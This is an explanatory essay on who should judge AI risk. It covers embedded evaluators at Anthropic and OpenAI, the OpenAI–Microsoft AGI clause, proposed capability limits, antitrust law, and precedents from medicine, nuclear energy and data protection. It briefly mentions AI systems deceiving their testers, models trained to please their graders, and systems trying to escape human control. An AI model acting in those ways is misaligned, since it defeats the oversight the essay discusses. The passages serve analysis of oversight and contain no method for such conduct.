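| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal version of one risk report | Anthropic could veto it, but did not | Anthropic could remove anything, but removed nothing |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Six people with company equipment and access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can remove material in agreed categories, and decides what falls into them |
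| Apollo's team inside OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Apollo publishes two reports | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's new terms are clearly better for the reviewer than the old ones. Under the old terms, Anthropic could have suppressed a review, and even though it chose not to, a reviewer might have softened a draft to avoid that risk. The agreed categories also rule out some excuses for cutting a passage. But if METR and Anthropic disagree about whether a sentence reveals a trade secret, Anthropic decides.

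OpenAI's terms are narrower. OpenAI gives Apollo's team access to the particular models, records and staff that each stage of the work needs. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee described a hidden problem, Apollo would therefore have a lead but would still have to prove it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused and how this limits the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the deal.

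The other three assessors have equally specific tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mostly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception.

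Both Mowshowitz and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) conclude that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz still welcomes it because OpenAI acted voluntarily and the assessors are credible. OpenAI also defined the assessors' task before choosing them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before anyone publishes them. That delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that the company has misjudged a risk.

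A dispute in Britain shows how far these rights extend beyond the reviewer. METR had used confidential data to report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. A House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted material could help competitors, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material, but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for it by 11 December.

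With the company's permission, METR had seen what an elected committee could not. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, sees this dependence as the main weakness. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that its social ties to AI companies would disqualify it under the rules for financial auditors. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

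METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties have not made it timid, but Anthropic could still revoke METR's access. Anthropic compares the new arrangement to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. However, a bank cannot end a government examiner's visit because it dislikes the findings. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

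Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that what companies say about losing control of AI is too vague for anyone to verify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a system would try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. Financial auditors, by contrast, can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on what counts as revenue. She thinks outside investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell good evaluators from lenient ones. In the longer run, she wants shared technical standards that somebody enforces across the industry, including internationally.

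### An expert panel and the AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to name a judge for a different question, whether a system is AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement gave it rights to use OpenAI's technology, but only technology from before AGI. In a public description of its structure, OpenAI said that its board would determine when the company had attained AGI, using the Charter's definition.

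OpenAI intended the clause to keep AGI under the control of a non-profit board. But the clause also let OpenAI end much of Microsoft's benefit from their contract by declaring that it had reached AGI, which gave Microsoft an equally strong reason to deny that any system was AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed on a financial test in 2023, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. That test is easier to check than the Charter's "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure whether a system outperforms humans. A company could earn $100 billion from a very good advertising system, or build a system that outperforms everyone and make no profit because it gives the system away.

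In October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business, the two companies changed the judge. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. They also made less depend on the verdict:

- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models developed after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
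- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, though it could spread the payments over a longer period.

It mattered who the judge was because so much money depended on the verdict. According to press reports, Microsoft's share was 20% of OpenAI's revenue. If that revenue had been $50 billion a year, a verdict one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $10 billion. The companies did not say in their announcement who would appoint the panel, what definition of AGI it would apply or whether the losing side could appeal. Even experts who fully agreed about what a system could do might have disagreed about whether it was AGI, as researchers did over the "sparks" of AGI in 2023.

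The companies amended the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 however far its technology advances, up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. The most valuable term that had depended on a finding of AGI now depends on a date and a sum of money. This was probably a sensible way for the two businesses to avoid an expensive argument, since it is easy to check whether a date has passed.

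Two companies can use a date to divide their income, but a date would be a poor solution for safety because nobody can schedule when a system becomes dangerous. The panel would have settled only what the two companies owed each other. It would have had no power to stop a release or protect anyone outside the contract, and its verdict would not have bound Google or Anthropic.

### A ban without a judge

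The Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Well over 100,000 people have signed it, including Bengio and Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It does not specify who would decide whether either condition has been met.

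Suppose 700 of 1,000 AI researchers surveyed say a particular plan for building superintelligence is safe, but only 40 of the 100 who specialise in safety agree. Whether that is a broad scientific consensus depends on who counts as a relevant scientist and how large a majority is enough. Many of the people who know most about such systems would also work for the companies that want to build them, so someone would have to decide whether to count their views. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has procedures for describing how far scientists agree. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could perhaps do something similar, but it could not lift a ban because its mandate prevents it from prescribing policy.

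Public support is easier to measure, though people could measure it in conflicting ways. The institute commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Public opinion could later change in one country but not in others. A government that won an election on other issues could claim public support, while campaigners insisted on a referendum. If the whole world bears the risk, it isn't obvious why a majority in the country with the leading companies should be enough.

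The conditions are necessary for lifting the ban, but the statement does not say that they are sufficient. Even if scientists and the public were convinced, somebody with authority over the ban would have to end it. Somebody would also have to decide, before any project succeeded, which projects the ban covered. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all people on essentially all cognitive tasks, and a company could claim until it succeeded that it was building something less capable.

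Still, the lack of a judge has a different effect here than in a company's framework. The statement makes prohibition the default, so the ban continues unless someone can establish that a consensus exists. Under Anthropic's current policy, an ambiguous finding does not by itself stop anything, although the company says it has erred on the side of caution. The choice of default therefore settles many disputed cases before any judge considers them. If the biologists and the company were deadlocked over the vaccine model, a rule of "no release until experts agree that it is safe" would favour the biologists, while "release unless experts agree that it is dangerous" would favour the company.

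The statement's brevity was also useful because it brought together people with very different politics, who might never have agreed on an agency or a voting rule. A campaign can reasonably ask governments to accept a goal and leave them to design the procedure. But a government that adopted the statement's wording as law would have to decide who judges, and it might then lose the support of some signatories.

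### Agreed limits on how capable AI may become

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Such an agreement is more attractive than one company's promise to pause, because a company that stopped at the limit would know that its competitors had promised to stop there too.

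Such an agreement needs a yardstick, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of pᵢ, then over N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

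For example, if a model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens that followed, its perplexity would be 4, meaning its predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is attractive because it gives one number and tends to fall steadily as developers train larger models on more text. OpenAI has published figures for its own models over time.

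Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

A hypothetical case shows how the first and third objections are connected. Suppose models may not have a perplexity below 5. One company has a model at 4.9 that has only learned to predict text. Another has a model at 5.1 that has also spent months practising software and laboratory tasks through reinforcement learning. The second is much more capable and dangerous, but only the first breaks the limit. Every company would have a reason to stop improving prediction at 5.1 and spend its money on reinforcement learning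 instead. Since reinforcement learning can also teach models to please whoever grades them, the limit could steer developers towards training that makes safety harder to judge.

Gaming the number would be easy because it depends on the text and on how the model divides that text into tokens. A company could train a model to predict one kind of writing badly without making it any less useful. Developers could address some of this by measuring uncertainty per character, and an outside body could keep the test passages secret. But somebody would have to run that body, and companies would have to let it test their unreleased models.

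Perplexity also has no natural threshold. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at the task than even fairly small models of the time. By this measure, AI passed human ability years ago, but it has not taken over most human work. A perplexity of 5 or 4 could serve as a limit only if someone had separately decided how much danger went with it.

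Kaplan's figures also raise a problem for the main alternative, a limit on computing power. He writes that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that better algorithms have driven most recent progress. Computing power is easier to count than capability, but a limit on it alone would therefore miss some of the models that matter most. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI and may prefer limits that suit Anthropic, but his objections are about how the measure works, and other researchers can check them.

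Even with a good metric, someone would have to choose each limit, measure the models and decide when the safeguards were adequate. If a committee of the developers did this, each company would judge its competitors and be judged by them. A company close to a limit would want to raise it, and one further behind would want to keep it unchanged, whatever either thought about safety. Embedded evaluators could measure the models, but under their present terms they can only report what they find. The remaining penalty for breaking the agreement would be that the other developers stopped keeping it, which would harm the public as well as the offender.

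### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

A contract with penalties might be stronger, but antitrust law restricts such agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

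Under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, the subscribers have to show an agreement. Similar public statements are usually weak evidence of one, because several executives can decide separately that AI is moving too fast. If the companies signed an agreement to limit AI capabilities, the next plaintiff would no longer have that difficulty, and the companies would have to argue that the agreement was reasonable.

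A 1978 US Supreme Court case suggests that safety alone might not justify an agreement to limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The argument that AI developers must stop racing because racing is dangerous sounds uncomfortably similar.

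AI companies could answer that a capability limit is closer to a product standard. Courts often allow competitors to write safety standards together if the procedure is fair and the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. An agreement to test for biological weapons risks before release fits that description fairly well, but an agreement not to sell models above a certain ability fits it less well, because customers pay for ability. The more a limit slows companies down, the more it looks like the agreements antitrust law exists to prevent. If a court found the agreement illegal, companies could not enforce it against each other in court.

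Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies could use a safety exemption to agree on prices or keep out new competitors. But companies would mainly learn from guidance what the government itself would challenge, and customers, who were the plaintiffs in September, could still sue.

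The companies face much less legal risk if they ask Congress for a limit together, because US antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. A limit from Congress would also bind developers who had refused to sign any agreement. In her letter to the House of Commons committee, White says that Amodei has called for legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. A public body would then have to decide what speed is too fast, and it would need to see the evidence that Anthropic has so far declined to show the committee.

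## How did medicine, nuclear energy and data protection get bodies to enforce their principles?

Like AI today, medicine, nuclear energy and data protection once had widely accepted principles but no strong body to apply them. A code of ethics for experiments on people existed by 1947. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want atomic energy only for peaceful use, and in 1980 the OECD adopted guidelines on privacy. All three fields now have bodies with legal powers, but none moved directly from principles to institutions.

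### Medicine: a scandal, then review boards, then principles

In the 1930s the US Public Health Service began a study of untreated syphilis in poor black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors withheld effective treatment long after other patients could get it, because treating the men would have interrupted the study. According to Davidson College's *Protecting Human Research Participants*, the study continued until 1972, when press reports caused an outcry. The Nuremberg Code, which came out of the trials of Nazi doctors 25 years earlier, made voluntary consent its first rule, but nobody enforced the code in the United States.

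The Senate held hearings, and two years after the exposure the U.S. Congress passed the *National Research Act* (1974). The Act required organisations seeking a federal health grant for research on people to show that they had set up an Institutional Review Board to protect them. It also created a commission to identify the ethical principles behind such research. Congress required the boards nearly five years before the commission's principles came out, although Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza (2025), in *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science*, credit the principles with leading to the boards. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1978) had issued basic rules six weeks before the Act.

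Congress required exactly five of the commission's eleven members to have experience of research on human subjects, so researchers could not form a majority. The health secretary had to publish each recommendation within 60 days, and then had 180 days to act on it or publish a decision not to. Congress also banned most federally funded research on living human fetuses until the commission had made recommendations on the subject. The Statement on Superintelligence similarly calls for a ban until certain conditions hold, but it does not name a body to decide whether they do.

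The commission published the Belmont Report in April 1979, and the full text is in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, on the US health department's website. It has three principles, each with a practical counterpart:

- Respect for persons requires informed consent.
- Beneficence requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits.
- Justice requires a fair choice of subjects, so that poor patients don't bear the risks of treatments that mainly help rich ones.

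The commissioners warned that these principles could not settle every case. Respect for persons, for example, seems to require letting prisoners volunteer for research, but also protecting them from pressure to volunteer. Unusually for the commission, the Belmont Report made no specific recommendations for administrative action. It didn't need to create a body to decide such cases, because review boards already existed.

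An institutional review board can stop a study by suspending or ending its approval if researchers ignore the board's requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm, under the federal rule in eCFR's *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*. The board must give reasons and report the decision to the government. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal money for both research and student programmes, according to Fordham University's *Role and Composition*. In 1991, 14 other federal departments and agencies adopted the health department's rules.

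The boards have two limits that matter for AI. First, many belong to the university or hospital whose research they review, so they have some of the same conflict of interest as an AI company's safety committee. Second, their job is to protect the people taking part in a study, and under federal rules they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge as a research risk. If such a board reviewed the vaccine model, the biologists' main worry, that somebody might later misuse the model, would be outside its remit.

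### What AI lacked in 2019

Medical ethicists developed a closely related approach, principlism, with four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. By 2019 many AI documents had adopted a very similar list. Mittelstadt argued that the resemblance was misleading, because medicine had four things that AI development lacked:

- **Common aims.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient first. AI companies' main duty is to their shareholders, and no single group has the place of the patient.
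- **Professional norms.** Doctors have centuries of writing on what makes a good doctor, which they have revised after scandals. AI developers come from many fields, and their professional codes were short and abstract.
- **Tested methods.** Ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents turn medical principles into daily practice. Researchers had methods for building values into technology, but had tried them mostly in universities.
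- **Accountability.** A doctor can lose a licence or face a malpractice claim. A programmer whom a professional society expels can go on programming.

He supported the last point with research on codes of conduct. One study found that the code of a leading computing society had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A review of many studies found that a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation also enforced it and made it part of its culture.

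Mittelstadt's paper is now partly out of date, since AI has gained some of what he found missing. The biggest gain is in accountability. The EU can fine model makers and order recalls, and California has taken OpenAI to court. But Mittelstadt suggested licensing individual developers of high-risk AI, which these laws do not require. AI has also gained some methods, including a European quality management standard, company safety frameworks and outside reviews. These can hardly be called proven, since Anthropic's quick biology tests can no longer show whether a model is dangerous.

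Progress on norms is weaker. Leading developers now usually publish a safety framework, but they can rewrite it within months. Developers still mostly lack common aims. OpenAI's directors have a duty to put its mission first on safety questions, which resembles a doctor's duty to a patient, but it applies to only one company.

The Tuskegee study suggests that Mittelstadt's four features do not matter equally. The doctors who ran it belonged to an old profession with a common aim and a duty to patients, yet the study ran for about 40 years. Mittelstadt accepts that medical standards have not prevented every abuse. After 1974, researchers with federal grants needed a committee's approval, and their employers could lose money if they went without it. AI could therefore improve a good deal through accountability alone, even if its developers never become a profession like medicine.

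### Nuclear energy: one aim, two plans

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a commission to propose ways of limiting atomic energy to peaceful purposes, eliminating atomic weapons and protecting countries that complied through inspection. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet Union had agreed to this on the condition that the commission answer to the Security Council on matters of security. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, whereas most members of the General Assembly were closer to the United States.

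An American panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer designed an international authority that would own or manage the world's dangerous nuclear activities. The panel left out enforcement to avoid implying distrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier who led the American negotiators, added it. His speech of 14 June, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no country could veto.

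International ownership was partly meant to make inspection easier. If only the authority could lawfully run uranium plants, inspectors could prove a breach by finding anyone else's plant, without having to work out whether it was secretly helping to make a bomb. Baruch also wanted the authority to lead the world in nuclear research, because otherwise its inspectors might not recognise misuse.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft treaty banning atomic weapons. The two plans had the same stated aim but differed on almost everything else.

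| Issue | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | An international authority owns or manages dangerous activities | Rejected as a way to keep an American monopoly |
| Inspection | Central to the plan, with free access for inspectors | Played down at first; by November, permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system |
| Veto | None over punishment | Stays |
| Order of steps | Controls first, then the United States gives up its bombs | Ban the weapons first, then work out detailed controls |

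Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. Gromyko told the UN Security Council in February 1947 that making a ban wait for the American plan had already wasted eight months (*Hundred and sixth meeting*, 1947).

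This disagreement about institutions was not entirely sincere. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's personal papers, quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given it up. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow called the Soviet proposal "thoroughly disingenuous". But the principle of peaceful use was broad enough that each government could claim it while proposing the institution that suited its own position.

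The UN commission adopted its report, including Baruch's ban on vetoes, on 30 December 1946. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

### A weaker agency that lasted

In December 1953, President Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in a much less demanding form. Countries would contribute nuclear material to an agency that would promote peaceful uses and check that nobody diverted the material to weapons. According to *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977), 81 countries adopted the agency's statute in October 1956. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) started work in 1957.

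The agency could do very little at first. Fischer, a former senior official, recalls in *Looking back* that in 1957 none of the four tasks Eisenhower had in mind was close to happening, and that the agency had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". Its board argued for weeks about which government should represent China. The agency found other work, such as technical assistance for developing countries, and made its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. In 1963 American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge, which let the agency build two comprehensive inspection systems between 1964 and 1971.

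The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, greatly expanded the role of those inspections. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep theirs but had to pursue disarmament in good faith. By 1987 the agency had safeguards agreements with 96 countries.

This settlement gave neither side its 1946 plan. Countries and companies own their reactors, contrary to Baruch's plan, but inspectors visit them, which is closer to what the Americans wanted. The IAEA can report a country that breaks its safeguards agreement to the Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions, much as Gromyko had insisted. The superpowers probably accepted the treaty because it restricted other countries far more than them. India, Pakistan and Israel never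 joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

Proposals for a similar AI agency, such as Belfield's, are therefore based on an institution that took years to become useful and still depends on the great powers to punish violators.

### Data protection: from a German state to the GDPR

Data protection also had official bodies before its best-known principles. The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970, when governments were building large computer databases, and appointed a commissioner to oversee it. Sweden created a national Data Inspection Board in 1973, and anyone who wanted to keep a computerised register of people needed its permission.

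The OECD's 1980 guidelines gave countries eight common principles, such as limiting the data organisations collect, specifying its purpose, and letting people see and correct their records. The guidelines were not binding, and each country could choose its own procedures and institutions. Several European countries relied on a specialised authority, while the United States had separate laws for subjects such as credit records and no general privacy regulator. Both approaches were compatible with the guidelines, so governments' agreement on the principles did not settle which institutions should enforce them.

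Floridi describes how privacy guidelines led in stages to binding law, but he leaves out much of the pressure from trade. The Council of Europe opened a binding data protection treaty for signature in 1981, but some countries still had no data protection law, and authorities elsewhere could restrict transfers of data to them. In 1989 the French authority stopped Fiat from sending staff records from France to Italy until the company signed a contract to protect them. Because such restrictions threatened the European single market, a 1995 EU directive required every member state to have at least one supervisory authority that worked with "complete independence".

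A court also had to interpret that phrase. German states supervised the authorities that oversaw private companies, and Germany argued that the authorities were independent enough if the companies could not influence them. In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled that the authorities had to be free of state influence too. By that test, the EU's AI Office would not be independent, because it is a department of the Commission.

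The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. It lets authorities stop a company from processing data and fine it up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Anyone whose data is involved can complain, and can go to court if the authority doesn't deal with the complaint or report on its progress within three months. The biologists have no comparable right before the AI Office.

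The EU's data protection regulation is the same in every member state, but enforcement still varies. One reason is that the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases. Ireland therefore handles most of the large cases against Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok, so if the Irish authority is slow or cautious, people across Europe are affected. Budgets and national procedures also differ. In Denmark, for example, the authority recommends a fine and the courts impose it.

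Authorities also judge similar facts differently. Ireland's authority proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for failing to explain how it used people's data. Other authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, told Ireland's authority to reconsider. It fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021. A joint board that can overrule its members can reduce these differences, although the process takes time. The EU has since adopted deadlines for cross-border cases, which will apply from 2027.

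### How the three histories compare

| | Medicine in the United States | Nuclear energy | Data protection in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Exposure of the Tuskegee study | The bomb, then fear that more countries would build one | Government databases, then barriers to trade in data |
| Existing institutions | A federal department that funded research; universities | The new United Nations, with its veto | National authorities, the EU and its courts |
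| Dominant power | The federal government, as funder | The United States and the Soviet Union | The EU, through its market |
| Time taken | 2 years from exposure to the Act; 17 more to a rule across government | 11 years to an agency, 16 to an inspection, 22 to the treaty | 15 years from the OECD guidelines to the directive, 38 to the GDPR |
| What the principles contributed | A common language for boards that already existed | A reason to negotiate, but no agreement on a design | Shared content for national laws |

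In each case, whoever controlled something that others needed had the most influence over the body that enforced the principles. Universities needed grants, countries wanted nuclear technology and companies wanted European customers. The principles helped mainly by making the bodies' decisions more consistent. Without the Belmont Report, hundreds of separate boards might have developed very different ideas of consent, and the OECD's privacy principles made it easier for countries to recognise one another's laws.

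Three successes are weak evidence that principles usually get a body to enforce them. The Biological Weapons Convention is a counterexample, and one uncomfortably close to the vaccine model. It opened for signature in 1972 and bans a whole class of weapons, but it still has no body to inspect compliance. Governments spent years negotiating one until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

### Would the same routes work for AI?

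AI changes quickly, which is a problem for all three models. Congress acted within two years of the Tuskegee exposure partly because the health department had already written guidelines in 1971. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models halfway through the process. Nuclear inspectors took 16 years to make their first visit, but a bomb needed the same few materials in 1962 as in 1946. A similar delay would do more damage with AI, because inspectors would be looking for systems that the inspectorate's founders had never imagined.

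Waiting for a scandal is also riskier with AI. Tuskegee harmed hundreds of men and their families before the government changed the rules. If the biologists are right about the vaccine model, the first AI disaster could kill far more people. Smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, might serve as a warning first.

Universities put their medical research before review boards because losing their federal grants would leave them in serious trouble. That threat would be weaker against the leading AI companies, which are privately owned and raise most of their money from investors and customers. Drug companies must also put their trials before review boards, because they need the US drug regulator's approval to sell their drugs. An AI law that required approval before release would work in much the same way.

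Private ownership of AI weakens the comparison with nuclear energy more than the comparison with data protection. In 1946 the American government owned its bombs and the plants that made them, so it could offer to give them up. With AI, it would have to bind American companies by law before it could promise anything to China. Data protection law has dealt with private companies from the start, and the GDPR applies even to companies outside the EU if they offer services to people there. That works as long as the companies want European customers. A similar rule for AI would not stop a company from training a dangerous model in another country if it never sold the model in Europe.

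General AI models are also hard to oversee because they have so many uses. A review board judges one study with a written plan, and a nuclear inspector tracks a few materials, but a general AI model has no such limits. Sweden had a smaller version of this problem when its permit system, which was manageable while few organisations had computers, became impractical as computers spread. In 1982 it restricted the permits mainly to sensitive registers. AI regulators might similarly have to license a small number of powerful models and leave most uses to general rules.

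Data protection law already covers many of those uses. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. The authority had staff, legal power and a clear subject to regulate before chatbots became popular. But its power came from the law on personal data, so it could not have blocked the vaccine model just because someone might use it to design a pathogen.

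## What would give a body the right to decide?

A law gave Italy's data protection authority the power to stop ChatGPT. That legal power does not establish whether the authority also had legitimacy, meaning that people had a moral duty to accept its order.

When a legitimate body gives an order, people have a reason to obey that depends on who gave the order rather than on its merits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls this a content-independent reason. If such a body forbids a company to release an AI system, the company has a reason to hold back even if it thinks the decision is mistaken. We cannot use the principle "AI should be safe" to determine which body is legitimate, but perhaps we could use a principle about who may give orders.

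Suppose the company behind the vaccine model has built a successor that counts as AGI and wants to deploy it. The company's board, a regulator created by the national legislature, or a UN agency created by treaty could decide whether it may. Each has judged many earlier systems, and people now know how those systems turned out. Suppose the board was right 90% of the time, the regulator 80% and the UN agency 70%, while the biologists, the company's engineers and rival developers would have been right 60% of the time on their own judgement. The board does best in this example because it knows its systems best, though in reality its financial interest could cancel that advantage.

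### Raz: authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority must serve the people it commands. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

- People would act better on the reasons they already have by following the body's orders than by following their own judgement. Raz called this the normal justification thesis.
- The body bases its orders on its own attempt to weigh those reasons.
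- Acting on the right reasons matters more, in this area of life, than deciding for oneself. Government psychologists might choose better friends for someone than he would, but that would not give them authority over his friendships.

Raz used "reasons" to mean whatever a person ought to take into account, whether or not the person knows it, so the company's reasons include the safety of strangers. An order also replaces the reasons behind it. An engineer who accepts the regulator's ruling does not weigh it against her own view of the risks, because the regulator has already weighed those risks.

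All three bodies meet the first condition, since each does better than 60%. Raz's test doesn't strictly rank the bodies, because it compares each one with its subjects' own judgement. But people who wanted to act on the right reasons would do best to follow the board, next best to follow the regulator, and least well to follow the UN agency. The second condition is harder for the board to meet, because it would have to give full weight to strangers' safety even when that cost its shareholders money.

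The test can also give one body authority over some people and not others. A rival laboratory that was right 85% of the time would do worse by obeying the regulator, so the regulator might have authority over weaker developers but not the strongest one. Raz accepted such results and doubted that states have as much authority as they claim. But he thought that much of a political body's authority comes from its ability to coordinate people. Even an excellent laboratory cannot ensure that its rivals will wait if it does, so a regulator that made them all wait could help the laboratory act better than it could alone.

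Some critics object that being right more often is the wrong kind of basis for authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of their examples. Stephen Darwall imagines a financial adviser whose client would do better by following her instructions. The client might be foolish to ignore her, but doesn't owe her obedience. Thomas Christiano imagines George, an opponent of the Nazis, who agrees to run one of their weapons factories because his incompetence will slow production. George acts best on his own reasons by obeying the Nazis, yet it seems perverse to say that they have authority over him.

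Raz could use the third condition to reply that people are entitled to manage their own money. He also distinguished a duty to do what a body orders from that body's right to demand it. But the biologists could accept that the board's judgement was better than theirs and still deny that the board was entitled to their obedience. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test does not identify when a democratic authority is legitimate, and Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that it cannot explain where democratic authority comes from. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, conceded that his account might look too thin and modified parts of it.

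### Democratic accounts: an equal say

Democratic accounts begin with the problem Waldron described, that people need common rules but disagree about which ones to have. Since nobody can get everything they want without somebody else losing out, a fair procedure gives everyone an equal vote and a real opportunity to join the debate. Those who lose the vote have a duty to comply even if they think the majority chose badly, because defying the result would mean claiming more say than their fellow citizens.

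Christiano adds that people need to be able to see that they are treated as equals. A company could not show this to the biologists by citing its own theory of fairness, because they might reject the theory. Giving them the same vote as everyone else would show it more clearly. The same idea limits majorities, which may not vote away a minority's basic equality.

On this view, the elected legislature has authority directly, and a regulator has it only by acting on the legislature's behalf. That link can weaken if officials have wide discretion and voters have little influence over them. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern must explain their decisions well enough for reasonably competent members of the community to tell that they are governed legitimately. A regulator that approved the AGI system without giving reasons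 would fail this test, however good the decision was.

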